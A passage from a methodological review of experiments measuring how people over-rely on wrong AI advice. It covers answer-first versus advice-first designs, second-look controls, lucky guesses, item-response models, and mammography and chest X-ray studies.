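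When there are more than two options, a rate that divides by all disagreements with wrong advice includes people who were wrong from the start. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, use this denominator in a study where doctors chose among four diagnoses. They report that doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they trusted it highly and 8% when they trusted it less. Without the AI, the doctors were right 74% of the time. The simulated AI picked its wrong diagnosis at random from the three wrong options, so a doctor who was wrong had a one-in-three chance of picking the same one. In 100 wrong-advice cases, about 74 first answers would be right, 9 would match the AI and 17 would be wrong in a different way. So about 17 of the 91 disagreements, or 19%, would involve a doctor whose first answer was already wrong.

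### Does committing to an answer change how people treat advice?

The main weakness of the answer-first design is that answering first may change how people respond to the advice. Someone who has already worked through a case can compare the advice with their own reasoning, which may help them spot an error. They may also be reluctant to change their mind, even when the advice is right. Either way, people in the experiment may resist wrong advice more than people who see the AI's answer straight away.

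Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found a large effect of this kind among trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Yan randomly assigned 240 trainees to three groups and analysed the results of 218. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched an expert panel's. One group judged each scenario before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and the third had no AI. Half of the recommendations were misleading.

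| | Judged first (72 people) | Saw advice first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice: right | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading advice: chose the AI's plan and reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right advice: right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Using the teachers who judged first to predict the behavior of teachers who see the advice immediately would have underestimated agreement with misleading advice by 21 percentage points. Judging first did no detectable harm when the advice was right, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest loss (odds ratio 0.82, 95% interval 0.60 to 1.13).

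The two procedures differed in more than order. The group that saw the advice first gave an answer, got a prompt to reread the scenario, and then answered again without seeing the advice a second time. The group that judged first got no such prompt between seeing the advice and giving its final answer. Yan therefore describes the result as an effect of the whole procedure. All participants also worked through the scenarios in the same order, and one panel decided which answers were right.

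An experiment on judging defendants had less clear results. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the last case its rating contradicted the witnesses. Half the participants judged the probability themselves (high, medium or low), then saw the AI's rating and either confirmed or changed their judgment. The other half saw the AI's rating before giving their judgment.

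On the last case, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right before they saw the AI's rating, compared with 36.8% of those who gave their own judgment after seeing it. The paper correctly describes this as evidence that people judge more accurately before they see wrong advice. But the 66.2% is effectively a baseline for accuracy without AI advice, so the 29-point gap measures the harm done by wrong advice and doesn't show that judging first protects anyone from it.

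Agudo and colleagues tested this by comparing the groups at the step where the AI's rating was on the screen. 43.2% of the people who had judged first were right then, compared with 34.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .256).

Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's wrong rating and 32 were right afterward. Only ten ended up agreeing with the AI, so at least seven who had been right must have changed their answer to "medium". A researcher who counted only switches to the AI's answer would have missed them.

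The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of them with wrong ratings. Agudo and colleagues made the evidence clearer to test whether people would follow errors in cases they "could easily resolve on their own". Wrong ratings still shifted people's judgments by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people put the probability of guilt at 18 on average if they hadn't seen the AI's rating and at 28 if they had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 without the rating and 71 with it.

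Judging first again made no detectable difference to how people responded once they saw the AI's rating. Among people who had judged first, 31.3% got all three wrong-advice cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others (p = .765), and 21.1% accepted at least one wrong rating, compared with 24.2% of the others (p = .545). The comparisons are fair because the researchers assigned the order at random. But participants gave their own judgments on the 100-point scale and responded to the AI on the three-point one, so we can't tell exactly who changed their mind. To measure that, answer-first studies should offer the same response options both times.

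In the face-matching experiment, people agreed with wrong predictions on 97 trials (37.6%) in the answer-first block and 73 (28.3%) in the simultaneous block. The article reports that overreliance fell from 2.12% of all trials with simultaneous advice to 0.9% in the answer-first block, because the 0.9% includes only people who switched to a wrong prediction, while the 2.12% includes everyone who agreed with one. Kokje and colleagues point out that the comparison reverses if it includes people whose first answer already matched the AI.

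Each pair of faces appeared in every kind of block for different participants, so people without advice should have matched the AI's wrong predictions about 25.6% of the time in both conditions. Simultaneous advice therefore raised agreement with wrong predictions by only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance, while advice that appeared after a contradiction raised it by 12.0 points. The sample of errors is small, since the AI was wrong on only nine of the 120 pairs.

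A contradiction may be more persuasive than a label shown from the start, because it draws attention to the disagreement. The AI was right on 92.5% of all pairs, but on only 64% of those where it contradicted someone (338 of 530), and people who didn't realise this may have trusted the contradictions too much. People in this block also got a second chance only when they disagreed with the AI. If the prediction was wrong, they were already right and could only do worse by changing their answer. If it was right, they could only do better, and people in this block made fewer errors on trials with correct predictions than they did with simultaneous advice (138 versus 192). Overall accuracy was about the same in the two blocks.

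Answering first reduced agreement with wrong advice in one of these three studies, made no detectable difference in another, and was associated with an increase in the third. Their procedures differed too much to show which feature caused the different results. The agreement rate from an answer-first experiment therefore can't substitute for the rate among people who see the advice immediately.

### Changes that have nothing to do with the advice

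People sometimes change their answer when they see a case again, even if they get no advice. Someone torn between two options may pick the other one the second time. Someone who rushed may notice a detail they had missed. Others may take being asked again as a hint that they were wrong. In the answer-first design, all these changes count as responses to the advice. In addition, some right first answers are lucky guesses, which people probably give up more readily.

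Researchers can measure this with a control group that answers, looks at the same case again without advice, and gives a final answer. Suppose 200 people are right at first. Of these, 100 see wrong advice, and 20 switch to the AI's answer. The other 100 only get a second look, and 6 change to that same answer. The advice then accounts for a net 14 of the 20 switches. Researchers can do the same for relative AI reliance by counting how many people correct a wrong answer after a second look without advice.

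The face-matching experiment had no such control. If 5% of the people who were right would have changed their answer on a second look without any advice, the AI did not cause about 10 of the 31 harmful switches. If 16% would have changed their answer, the advice had no net effect on these trials.

If a control for that experiment gave people a second look only when they contradicted the AI, they might work out that being asked again meant they were probably wrong. The researchers would also have to give second looks on some trials where the person and the AI agreed, then compare only the trials where they disagreed.

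Yan's no-AI group is nearly a second-look control. Its members judged each scenario, got a prompt to reread it, and judged it again. But Yan calculates harmful changes only for the people who judged before seeing the AI's advice, so we can't subtract the harmful changes that rereading alone would cause. Those people went from right to wrong on 10.3% of the trials with misleading advice. Their final answers were right on 53.5% of those trials, so at most 63.8% of their first answers were right. They therefore abandoned at least 16% of their right first answers (10.3 ÷ 63.8).

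Yan's other results suggest that many people also changed from a wrong answer to the right one. With misleading advice, the people who judged first did about as well as the no-AI group (odds ratio 1.13, 95% interval 0.86 to 1.47), which implies that about 51% of the no-AI group's answers were right. If the people who judged first also started at 51%, losing 10.3 points would have left them at about 41%, yet they finished at 53.5%. Roughly 13% of their answers must then have gone from wrong to right, though the interval allows anything from about 7% to 20%. Some people may have found the right answer by seeing what was wrong with the recommendation, while others may simply have thought again. Either way, the 10.3% probably includes some changes that would have happened without any advice.

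### Matching the order to the question

An answer-first design suits researchers who want to know which people abandon right answers, or on which cases. It also measures the average effect of advice more precisely, because it compares each person's answers before and after the advice. In the face-matching experiment, the standard error of the 12-point increase in agreement is about 2 points if one treats the trials as independent. With two separate groups of the same size, one unaided and one advised, it would have been about 4 points. Each group would have needed about four times as many trials to match the precision of the answer-first design.

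The design also works well for comparing kinds of help, such as advice with and without an explanation. Researchers should assign the kind of help at random after the first answer, or at least make sure it can't affect first answers. Otherwise the people who were right at first may differ between the groups, as may have happened with the two disease models.

In some real systems, people answer before they see the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting people decide first and using the AI as a second opinion that warns them of possible mistakes. An answer-first experiment reproduces this arrangement, including any effect of having committed to an answer.

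Other systems show their output first, and studies of those need an advice-first design. RisCanvi, for example, estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend, and officials see its estimate before they confirm or change it. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite. An advice-first experiment with a no-aid baseline could estimate how much of the officials' agreement is due to RisCanvi.

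Researchers can run both designs in one experiment by randomly assigning people to answer first or to see the advice first. The answer-first group's initial answers also provide a no-advice baseline for the advice-first group, if earlier advice hasn't influenced those answers. A third group that reconsiders its answers without seeing advice would show how often people change their answers anyway.

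## How should results be divided by whether people are right alone?

Wrong advice can spoil only answers that would have been right without it, so researchers often stratify their results (analyse groups of cases or people separately) by whether the answer is right without the AI. They can sort whole cases using answers from people who work without the AI, or sort single trials by each person's own first answer. They can also use a statistical model to estimate the chance that a particular person would have got a particular case right alone.

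Imagine that 100 people answer a four-option question, see wrong advice and answer again:

| First answer | Final: right | Final: the AI's wrong answer | Final: another wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 58 | 20 | 2 | 80 |
| The AI's wrong answer | 2 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Another wrong answer | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 61 | 34 | 5 | 100 |

Sorting by case can overstate overreliance. This question would count as easy because 80% of people get it right alone, so a researcher might treat all 34 acceptances of the wrong advice as overreliance. But 14 of the 34 came from people who would have erred alone, and such people tend to be overrepresented among those who end on the AI's answer. Sorting by case also hides differences between people. Unaided accuracy of 80% could mean that everyone has the same chance of being right, or that half the people are right 98% of the time and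 the other half 62%.

Sorting by first answer leaves out the 20 people who began wrong, so the researcher counts 20 switches among 80 people, or 25%. But a first answer may not reflect what someone knew. Someone who knows the answer but clicks the wrong button is grouped with the people who were wrong, and someone who guesses correctly is grouped with the people who knew.

A model can estimate each person's chance of being right alone instead of forcing anyone into a group. It might give one person a 92% chance and another 60%. The researcher still doesn't know whether either person would have been right, and the percentages are only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

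### Lucky first answers

On a four-option question, someone who guesses at random is right a quarter of the time. If he guesses right and then defers to wrong advice, this counts as a caused error by the definition used so far. The loss is real, because a group of guessers who would have got 25% right alone gets none right after deferring. But the guesser had no knowledge of his own to rely on, and deferring was sensible if he could expect the AI to be right more than a quarter of the time.

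Researchers can estimate how many right answers are lucky. Suppose a question has four options, and everyone either knows the answer or picks an option at random. Guessers then choose each of the three wrong options as often as the right one, so the number of lucky answers is the number of wrong answers divided by three. If 55 of 100 people are right, 45 are wrong, so 15 of the 55 right answers were lucky. If all the guessers follow wrong advice and nobody who knows the answer does, people give up 27% of their right answers, all of them lucky guesses.

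If *p* is unaided accuracy and *n* is the number of options, the share of right answers that are lucky guesses is (1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1) × *p*).

| Unaided accuracy | Lucky share, two options | Lucky share, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 82% | 27% |
| 80% | 25% | 8% |
| 95% | 5% | 2% |

Lucky guesses are the biggest problem in tasks with two options. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, when the AI's prediction was wrong, people's first answer was right on 192 trials and wrong on 66. If the 66 wrong answers were guesses, then about 66 of the 192 right answers were probably lucky guesses too. People later gave up a right answer on only 31 trials, so all of those switches could have come from people who were guessing.

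The estimate is rough. If many people hold the same misconception, fewer of them are guessing, so fewer right answers are lucky. If people can rule out some options, their guesses succeed more often than the formula implies.

Lucky guesses are also a problem on hard questions with more options. In the study by Bo and colleagues, 36% of first answers to five-option LSAT questions were right, so by the same formula 44% of those right answers were lucky. Their version of relative self-reliance also includes people whose first answer was wrong but different from the AI's. If wrong answers were spread evenly across the options, those people made up more than half of the denominator (48 of every 84).

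One remedy is to ask people how sure they are before they see the advice, and to analyse confident right answers separately. This doesn't identify people who are confident for bad reasons, and some people say "very sure" far more readily than others. Asking may also change how people behave. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, suggest that rating their confidence may have made participants deliberate more and so use the AI's advice better. Researchers who want confidence ratings should therefore collect them in every condition.

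Another remedy is to ask twice without the AI. In the example with 55% accuracy, 60 of the 100 people are guessing. About 15 of them are right once, but fewer than four are right twice, so the share of guessers among those counted as right falls from 27% to about 9%. This works only if people don't repeat their earlier answer, so the second question should be equivalent, such as the same sum with different numbers. Asking twice takes twice as long, and it excludes people who know the answer but slip once.

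### Estimating each person's chance of being right

Item-response models use a person's answers to many questions to judge how likely they are to get any one of them right. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, use this formula:

log(θ ÷ (1 − θ)) = *s* × *a* − *d*

Here θ is the chance that a person answers a case correctly, *a* is the person's ability and *d* is the case's difficulty. Discrimination, *s*, is how sharply the case separates able people from less able ones. Ability has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

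For a case with *s* = 1 and *d* = −1.39, a person of average ability has θ = 80%, someone one standard deviation above average has 92%, and someone one standard deviation below has 60%. If *s* were 2, the last two figures would be 97% and 35%. So a case that an average person gets right 80% of the time may be one that one participant almost always gets right and another usually gets wrong.

Researchers estimate these values together from a record of who got which questions right. If someone gets a hard question right despite failing several easier ones, the model estimates that they had a low chance of answering it correctly, so the right answer was probably lucky. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) pools information across questions in this kind of model, which helps when few people have answered each one.

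The formula doesn't account for guessing. θ can fall towards zero for a weak person on a hard case, although guessing alone would give a 25% chance of a right answer on a four-option question. Researchers can instead model the chance of a right answer as 0.25 + 0.75 × θ, so that θ becomes roughly the chance of knowing the answer.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, estimates ability from each person's overall accuracy and response time, but doesn't estimate how hard each puzzle is. Researchers can use this simpler method to rank people, but not to sort individual trials by whether the person would have solved the puzzle alone. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) estimates how likely a person is to be right on a particular case. Its method fits a set of decision rules to the person's past choices, lets the person correct the rules, and then checks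 how well the rules perform on similar cases. It is meant to help people decide during a task whether to trust the AI or themselves, but researchers could use the same estimates to divide results.

The estimates have to come from unaided answers. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, fitted an item-response model to data from 667 people who solved problems with and without AI. They found that solving problems alone and working with an AI are distinct abilities, so a participant's score with the AI is a poor guide to what they could have done without it.

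### When the denominators differ

Suppose two groups of 100 people each see wrong AI advice. Before seeing it, 80 people in the first group and 50 in the second have the right answer. In each group, 30 of them switch to the AI's answer, so the switching rates are 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5% and 30 ÷ 50 = 60%. The first group's lower rate may be due entirely to who was counted in the denominator, rather than to better resistance to the advice.

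Suppose the group with 80 right answers had a short lesson beforehand. In each group, 40 of the people who were right had only a shaky grasp of the answer, and 30 of those 40 switched. The people with a firm grasp, 10 without the lesson and 40 with it, never switched. The lesson taught 30 more people the answer, which is worth doing, but it didn't change how anyone who would have been right without it treated the advice.

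The lesson might instead have taught people to check the AI. We can't tell from the counts which happened. If the lesson didn't make anyone wrong who would otherwise have been right, then about 50 of the 80 would have been right without it. Those 50 may have made anywhere from none to all of the 30 switches, so their switching rate after the lesson is between 0% and 60%, compared with 60% without it. The lesson may therefore have had no effect on how often they switched, or it may have stopped them from switching entirely.

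Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, describe this as a general problem in experiments. Random assignment makes whole groups comparable, but subgroups that the treatment helped to form may not be. In a summary of the paper, they add that researchers often can't remove the bias or estimate how large it could be without strong assumptions. Measuring the dividing variable before the treatment avoids the bias, but Blackwell and colleagues point out that in political experiments this can prime people and change how they respond. Asking people for their own answer before showing them AI advice has much the same trade-off.

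If researchers assign the treatment at random after people give their first answer, the people who were right at first differ between the groups only by chance, so a difference in their switching rates is good evidence of a difference in resistance. Suppose 64 people in each group were right at first, and 24 switched in one group and 38 in the other. The rates would again be about 37.5% and 60%, but this time the treatment would be the likely cause. With 100 people per group, the percentage who were right at first would differ by more than about 13 points by chance only one time in 20. A gap of 30 points, such as 80% in one group and 50% in the other, would suggest that something had gone wrong with the assignment.

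Some treatments, such as training or an interface that people use throughout, have to come before the first answer. Researchers can then compare final accuracy on the error cases for everyone, including people whose first answer was wrong. To stratify the results, they can group cases by how accurately a separate sample answers them unaided, or group people by their scores on an ability test taken before the treatment. Both methods classify individual trials less precisely than first answers do, but the treatment can't alter the classification.

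Scoring people only on the trials where they initially disagree with the AI doesn't remove the effect of how accurate they are alone. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), a study of how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, presents this score as less dependent on initial accuracy. But suppose a task has two options, the AI is right 80% of the time, and two groups of people always give in when they disagree with it. If their errors are unrelated to the AI's, the group that is right 60% of the time alone will score 73% and the group that is right 80% of the time alone will score 50%, even though both treat the advice identically.

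### Trivia questions that are harder for the AI

*AI, Take the Wheel* sorted questions by how hard they were for people and for AI. In its tournaments, 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams. On the questions that matter here, a team conferred and gave an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The researchers called a question hard if average accuracy was below 40%, medium between 40% and 70%, and easy above 70%, separately for people and AI. They then compared the two:

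| Category | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harder for people | AI more accurate by over 20 points | 45% |
| Harder for AI | People more accurate by over 20 points | 11% |
| Hard for both | Both below 40% | 18% |
| Balanced | All others | 26% |

These categories suit research on how people and AI can complement each other, but they don't pick out the best cases for measuring overreliance, where people's own accuracy matters more than the gap between their accuracy and the AI's. A question that people get right 45% of the time and the AI 20% counts as harder for AI, though most teams would get it wrong without the AI. A question that people get right 90% of the time and the AI 75% counts as balanced, though nearly every team could catch the AI's mistakes on it.

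The labels may also be noisy. The teams gave 1,440 answers to 420 question parts, or between three and four each. If the researchers classified each part separately, they may have labeled some easy parts as hard by chance. When 80% of teams would get a part right, there is still about a 10% chance that at most one of three teams answers it correctly.

One of the study's results on reliance did vary with question difficulty. When the two AI systems disagreed, teams got better at picking the right one over the tournament, from 27.1% of the time to 75.0%, and the improvement was clearest on the hardest questions. But the themes changed between rounds, so some of the gain may have come from the change in questions.

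The study breaks down harmful switches by the teams' confidence and by what the AI systems answered, rather than by the four categories. The percentages imply these counts:

| Teams that were right at first | Cases | Switched to a wrong answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 666 | 11 | 1.7% |
| At least one AI agreed with the team | 604 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Neither AI agreed with the team | 62 | 8 | 12.9% |
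| Team was confident | 632 | 8 | 1.3% |
| Team was unsure | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |

The headline rate of 1.7% is low largely because the 666 cases seem to include many on which both AI systems were right. The two systems agreed with each other on 421 cases. They can have contradicted the team on at most 62 of these, so on at least 359 they both gave the team's right answer and nobody could have been misled. Excluding those cases raises the rate to at least 3.6%. When both systems contradicted a team that was right, the rate was 12.9%, but this is based on only 62 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 23%.

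The breakdown also casts doubt on the paper's claim that harmful switches rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. It shows no harmful switches among the 421 cases of agreement, so the eight in the table must have occurred when the systems gave two different wrong answers.

Teams gave up right answers more often when they were unsure than when they were confident, as one would expect if some of those answers were guesses. But lucky guesses can't have been common, because the questions weren't multiple choice and teams were unsure of only 34 of their 666 right answers.

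### Inferring an answer that nobody gave

An advice-first experiment doesn't collect unaided answers, but Tejeda and colleagues developed a way to infer them from each person's performance on other cases. They had 60 people sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as cat, truck and knife. People alternated between 48 images with AI advice and 16 without it. The order was random, so each image received about 15 unaided answers and 45 advised ones. After each image, people rated their confidence and learned the right answer.

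The model works in three steps:

1. Use the unaided answers to estimate each person's ability and each image's difficulty.
2. For each image that a person saw with advice, calculate θ, the chance that they would have been right alone. Spread the remaining chance evenly over the 15 wrong labels.
3. Assume that people keep their own answer if it matches the AI's, and otherwise switch to the AI's answer with some probability. Find the switching probabilities that best fit the answers people actually gave.

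For wrong advice, this is equivalent to applying Berger and colleagues' acceptance formula, (*f* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*), to each person and image, where *f* is the rate of matching the AI's answer with advice and *m* is the rate without it. Suppose people have an 80% chance of being right alone on certain images and give the AI's wrong answer on 30% of them after seeing the advice. In the model, *m* is 0.2 ÷ 15, or 1.3%, so the probability of switching to the AI's answer is 29%. People who would have been right alone then give the AI's wrong answer in 0.8 × 0.29, or 23%, of all cases, which is 23 of every 30 answers that match the wrong advice.

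This result depends heavily on errors being evenly spread, but people and the AI may well both mistake a blurred truck for a car. If people working alone would have made the AI's mistake 15% of the time, the switching probability falls to 18%, and only 14 of every 30 matching answers would have been right without the advice. Tejeda and colleagues mention that the model could allow for people preferring some labels, but it would also need to estimate which labels they confuse on each image. That would be hard to do well with 15 unaided answers per image.

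The model also lets the switching probability depend on the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's overall accuracy, but not on whether the advice is right. People can see the image, so they will probably reject a wrong label more readily than a right one even at the same confidence levels. If so, the model overstates how often people accept wrong advice. The model by Berger and colleagues has one rate for taking right advice after a wrong answer and another for taking wrong advice after a right one. A researcher studying overreliance could combine these separate rates with the inferred unaided answers.

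Tejeda and colleagues assume that people try equally hard with and without advice, and that their willingness to accept it stays the same. That willingness probably changes, because people get feedback after each image, but the researchers leave such learning to future work. Raees and Papangelis list changes in reliance over time among the field's least explored topics.

To check the model, the researchers ran an answer-first experiment with another 75 people, which showed directly how often people switched when they disagreed with the AI. In both the inferred and the observed rates, people switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate, though the exact rates differed somewhat. The comparison combined right and wrong advice, so it supports the model's estimates of acceptance in general more than its estimates of overreliance. It also assumes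 that answering first doesn't change how people treat advice. Accuracy with the AI was similar in the two experiments, which suggests that any such change was small on this task.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with 132 people and concluded that participants showed no automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's recommendations. They compared participants' accuracy with that of someone who always chose the AI's answer. This comparison rules out complete deference, but someone who accepted half of the AI's wrong answers could still be counted as showing no automation bias. Since the same images also had unaided answers, they could have looked separately at wrong advice on images that people usually got right on their own.

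### What to report

For each error case, researchers should publish how many people answered it without the AI, what share were right, and what share gave the AI's wrong answer. Readers can then apply their own cut-off for an easy case, or check whether the result depends on one or two cases where most people would have made the AI's mistake on their own. *ChatBench* shows that this can be done on a large scale. It is a public dataset of 396 questions with answers from people alone, AI models alone and people using the models.

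In an answer-first experiment, researchers should also report the full table of first and final answers separately for each condition, like the one above for 100 people. Readers can use it to work out the follow rate (34% in the example), the share of right answers that people gave up for the AI's (25%) and the net loss of accuracy (19 points). They can't work these out from a percentage without its denominator. Researchers should also say how many participants had no right first answers on error cases, because those participants have no individual rate. If researchers use a model, they should publish its estimated chances and show how the results change under other assumptions about which mistakes people make.

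The margins of error need to allow for variation between people and between cases, because each person answers several cases and many people answer each case, so the trials aren't independent. Suppose wrong advice lowers accuracy by 15 points on average, but the drop varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points. With four error cases, the standard error is at least 20 ÷ √4 = 10 points, however many people take part. With 25 cases, the minimum is 4 points. According to *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, when the same people respond to the same set of cases, adding participants raises the chance of detecting an effect only up to a ceiling, which can be low if the cases are few or unsuitable.

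A statistical model with separate terms for people and cases gives suitable intervals, but with only three or four error cases it can barely estimate how much cases vary. Researchers can leave out the variation between cases if they claim only that people overrelied on the particular cases tested. Most want to draw conclusions about a kind of task, such as matching faces or checking diagnoses, and for that they need a good number of error cases.

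## How do medical studies handle cases on which experts differ?

Medical experiments mostly use images of real patients, and specialists often disagree about them. Researchers can't redraw a mammogram to make the correct answer clearer, as they could with a maze. The images that software gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. A pilot study would show which images most specialists read correctly without AI, but few specialists have time for one.

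*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. The researchers made up a category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

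| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody read the same mammograms without suggestions. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The last two columns also describe different mammograms, although *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a guide for sonographers, states that accuracy collapsed "despite the underlying images being identical".

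The gap between the two columns has three parts:

gap = gain from right advice + difference in unaided accuracy between the two sets + loss from wrong advice.

The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 59.9 points higher with right suggestions than with wrong ones. If they would have scored 70% on both sets alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 10 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 50. If they would have scored 40% alone, right suggestions raised it by about 40 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 20. The truth may well be closer to the second scenario than readers would assume from the headline figures, because with right suggestions, radiologists with five months' experience did almost as well as colleagues with more than ten years', which they probably wouldn't have done alone.

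When software makes real errors, differences in difficulty between cases can account for most of such a gap. Patient Care, a publication for doctors, reported on a study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. With the software, doctors found 83.1% of the cancers it had marked and 30.1% of those it hadn't, a gap of 53 points. Without it, they found 82.7% and 37.4% of the same two groups. So 45 of the 53 points came from differences in how hard the cancers were to find, and only about 7 from harm done by the missing marks.

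Difficulty probably matters much less in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, because invented errors don't automatically fall on hard images. Suppose they picked the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions at random, and unaided accuracy varied between mammograms with a standard deviation of 30 points, about as much as in the British screening data described below. Average unaided accuracy on those 12 and on the others would then differ by more than 20 points only one time in 20. A deliberate choice could have produced a larger difference. But for difficulty to explain the whole gap, the inexperienced radiologists' unaided accuracy would have to be 20% on the 12 mammograms, the same as guessing at random on a five-point scale, and 80% on the others. That is hard to believe, so the wrong suggestions almost certainly lowered accuracy, though the experiment can't show whether the loss was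 nearer 20 points or 50.

The scale causes a further problem, since even with the right category on the screen, very experienced radiologists chose a different one 18% of the time. Some of these ratings may have been slips, but others probably reflect disagreement about where one category ends and the next begins. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee doctors, handles this by grouping the categories according to what a doctor would do next. Categories 1 and 2 count as benign, 3 as intermediate, and 4 and 5 as malignant, so a trainee who answers 4 when the answer key has 5 is still right. But the simulation counts every match with the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even when the trainee would have given the same answer alone.

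### Cancers that the software missed

Researchers can avoid arguments about categories by using cases whose outcome was later confirmed. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used mammograms whose diagnosis was confirmed by a biopsy or by a clear result at the next screening. However, a biopsy can confirm a cancer that nobody could have seen on the mammogram.

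Their experiment grew out of a British trial of ImageChecker, a program that marks possible signs of cancer on mammograms. The program missed only about 16 cancers in that trial, too few to study how its failures affected people, so the researchers assembled 60 new cases. These included 30 cancers, 20 of which the program had missed by marking either nothing or the wrong place.

All 20 readers had taken part in the earlier trial, where the program missed roughly a third of the cancers. The researchers didn't want them to notice that it now missed two thirds, because they might then have changed how they used its marks. So the researchers kept the set's size and false alarm rate close to those in the earlier trial, and the number of correctly marked cancers only slightly lower. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to failures by a program they had learned to trust when it made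 fewer errors.

The researchers gave every reader the program's output because they had only meant to estimate how often people fail when the program fails. But the readers recalled just 52% of the cancers for further tests, far fewer than expected. The program's missing marks might have misled them, or the cancers might have been too hard for anyone to see. To find out which, the researchers gave the same mammograms to 19 other readers without the program's output.

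The readers without the program found significantly more cancers, and the difference was largest for the cancers the program had missed. For these, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, quote detection rates of 21% with the program and 46% without it. These rates can't cover all 20 missed cancers. A reader who found 21% of them would have found about 4, and would then have had to find more than 11 of the 10 correctly marked cancers to reach the overall rate of 52%. The rates probably apply only to cancers on mammograms with no marks at all.

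Both explanations were partly right for those cancers. Readers missed the cancer in about 79% of readings with the program and in 54% without it. The program's failure to flag the cancer therefore accounts for a net 25 points, or roughly a third of the misses with the program. The limits used earlier for groups with and without AI imply that between 25% and 46% of readings went from right to wrong.

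The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The groups had similar experience, but 12 of the 20 readers who used the program were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 who didn't. The trial had classed radiologists as the more highly qualified readers, so this imbalance would tend to hide any harm the program caused.

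### The same readers with and without AI

Bernstein and colleagues removed differences between readers by having the same radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times, with more than three months between sessions on average. Half of the patients had biopsy-confirmed lung cancer, and the others had no nodule or mass on a CT scan taken within two weeks of the X-ray. For each image, the radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw made-up AI results that were wrong on 12 images, with four cancers marked normal and eight healthy patients marked abnormal.

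| | Wrong without AI | Wrong with wrong AI results | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cancers that the AI called normal | 2.7% | 33.0% | 30% to 33% |
| Eight healthy patients whom the AI called abnormal | 51.4% | 86.0% | 35% to 49% |

The AI figures come from the session in which the radiologists believed the hospital would keep the AI's results and saw no box around suspicious areas. The radiologists made somewhat fewer errors when they believed the results would be deleted, or when the AI drew a box on images it called abnormal.

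The four cancers are nearly ideal error cases. Radiologists almost always recommended follow-up for them without AI, so nearly every later miss replaced a correct decision. The eight healthy patients are much less useful, because the radiologists already wanted to scan half of them. Wanting those scans may not have been a mistake, since a doctor can reasonably order a scan for a shadow that turns out to be harmless.

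The sample is tiny. The researchers excluded one of the six radiologists, who had partly guessed the purpose of the experiment. The other five read four missed cancers each, for 20 readings per session, and the 2.7% is a statistical model's estimate with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 16.0%. The session without AI also always came first, but a change in the radiologists' habits over time can't easily explain the results. If they had only become more reluctant to order scans, they would have missed more cancers but scanned fewer healthy patients. Instead, both kinds of error rose, each in the direction of the AI's mistake.

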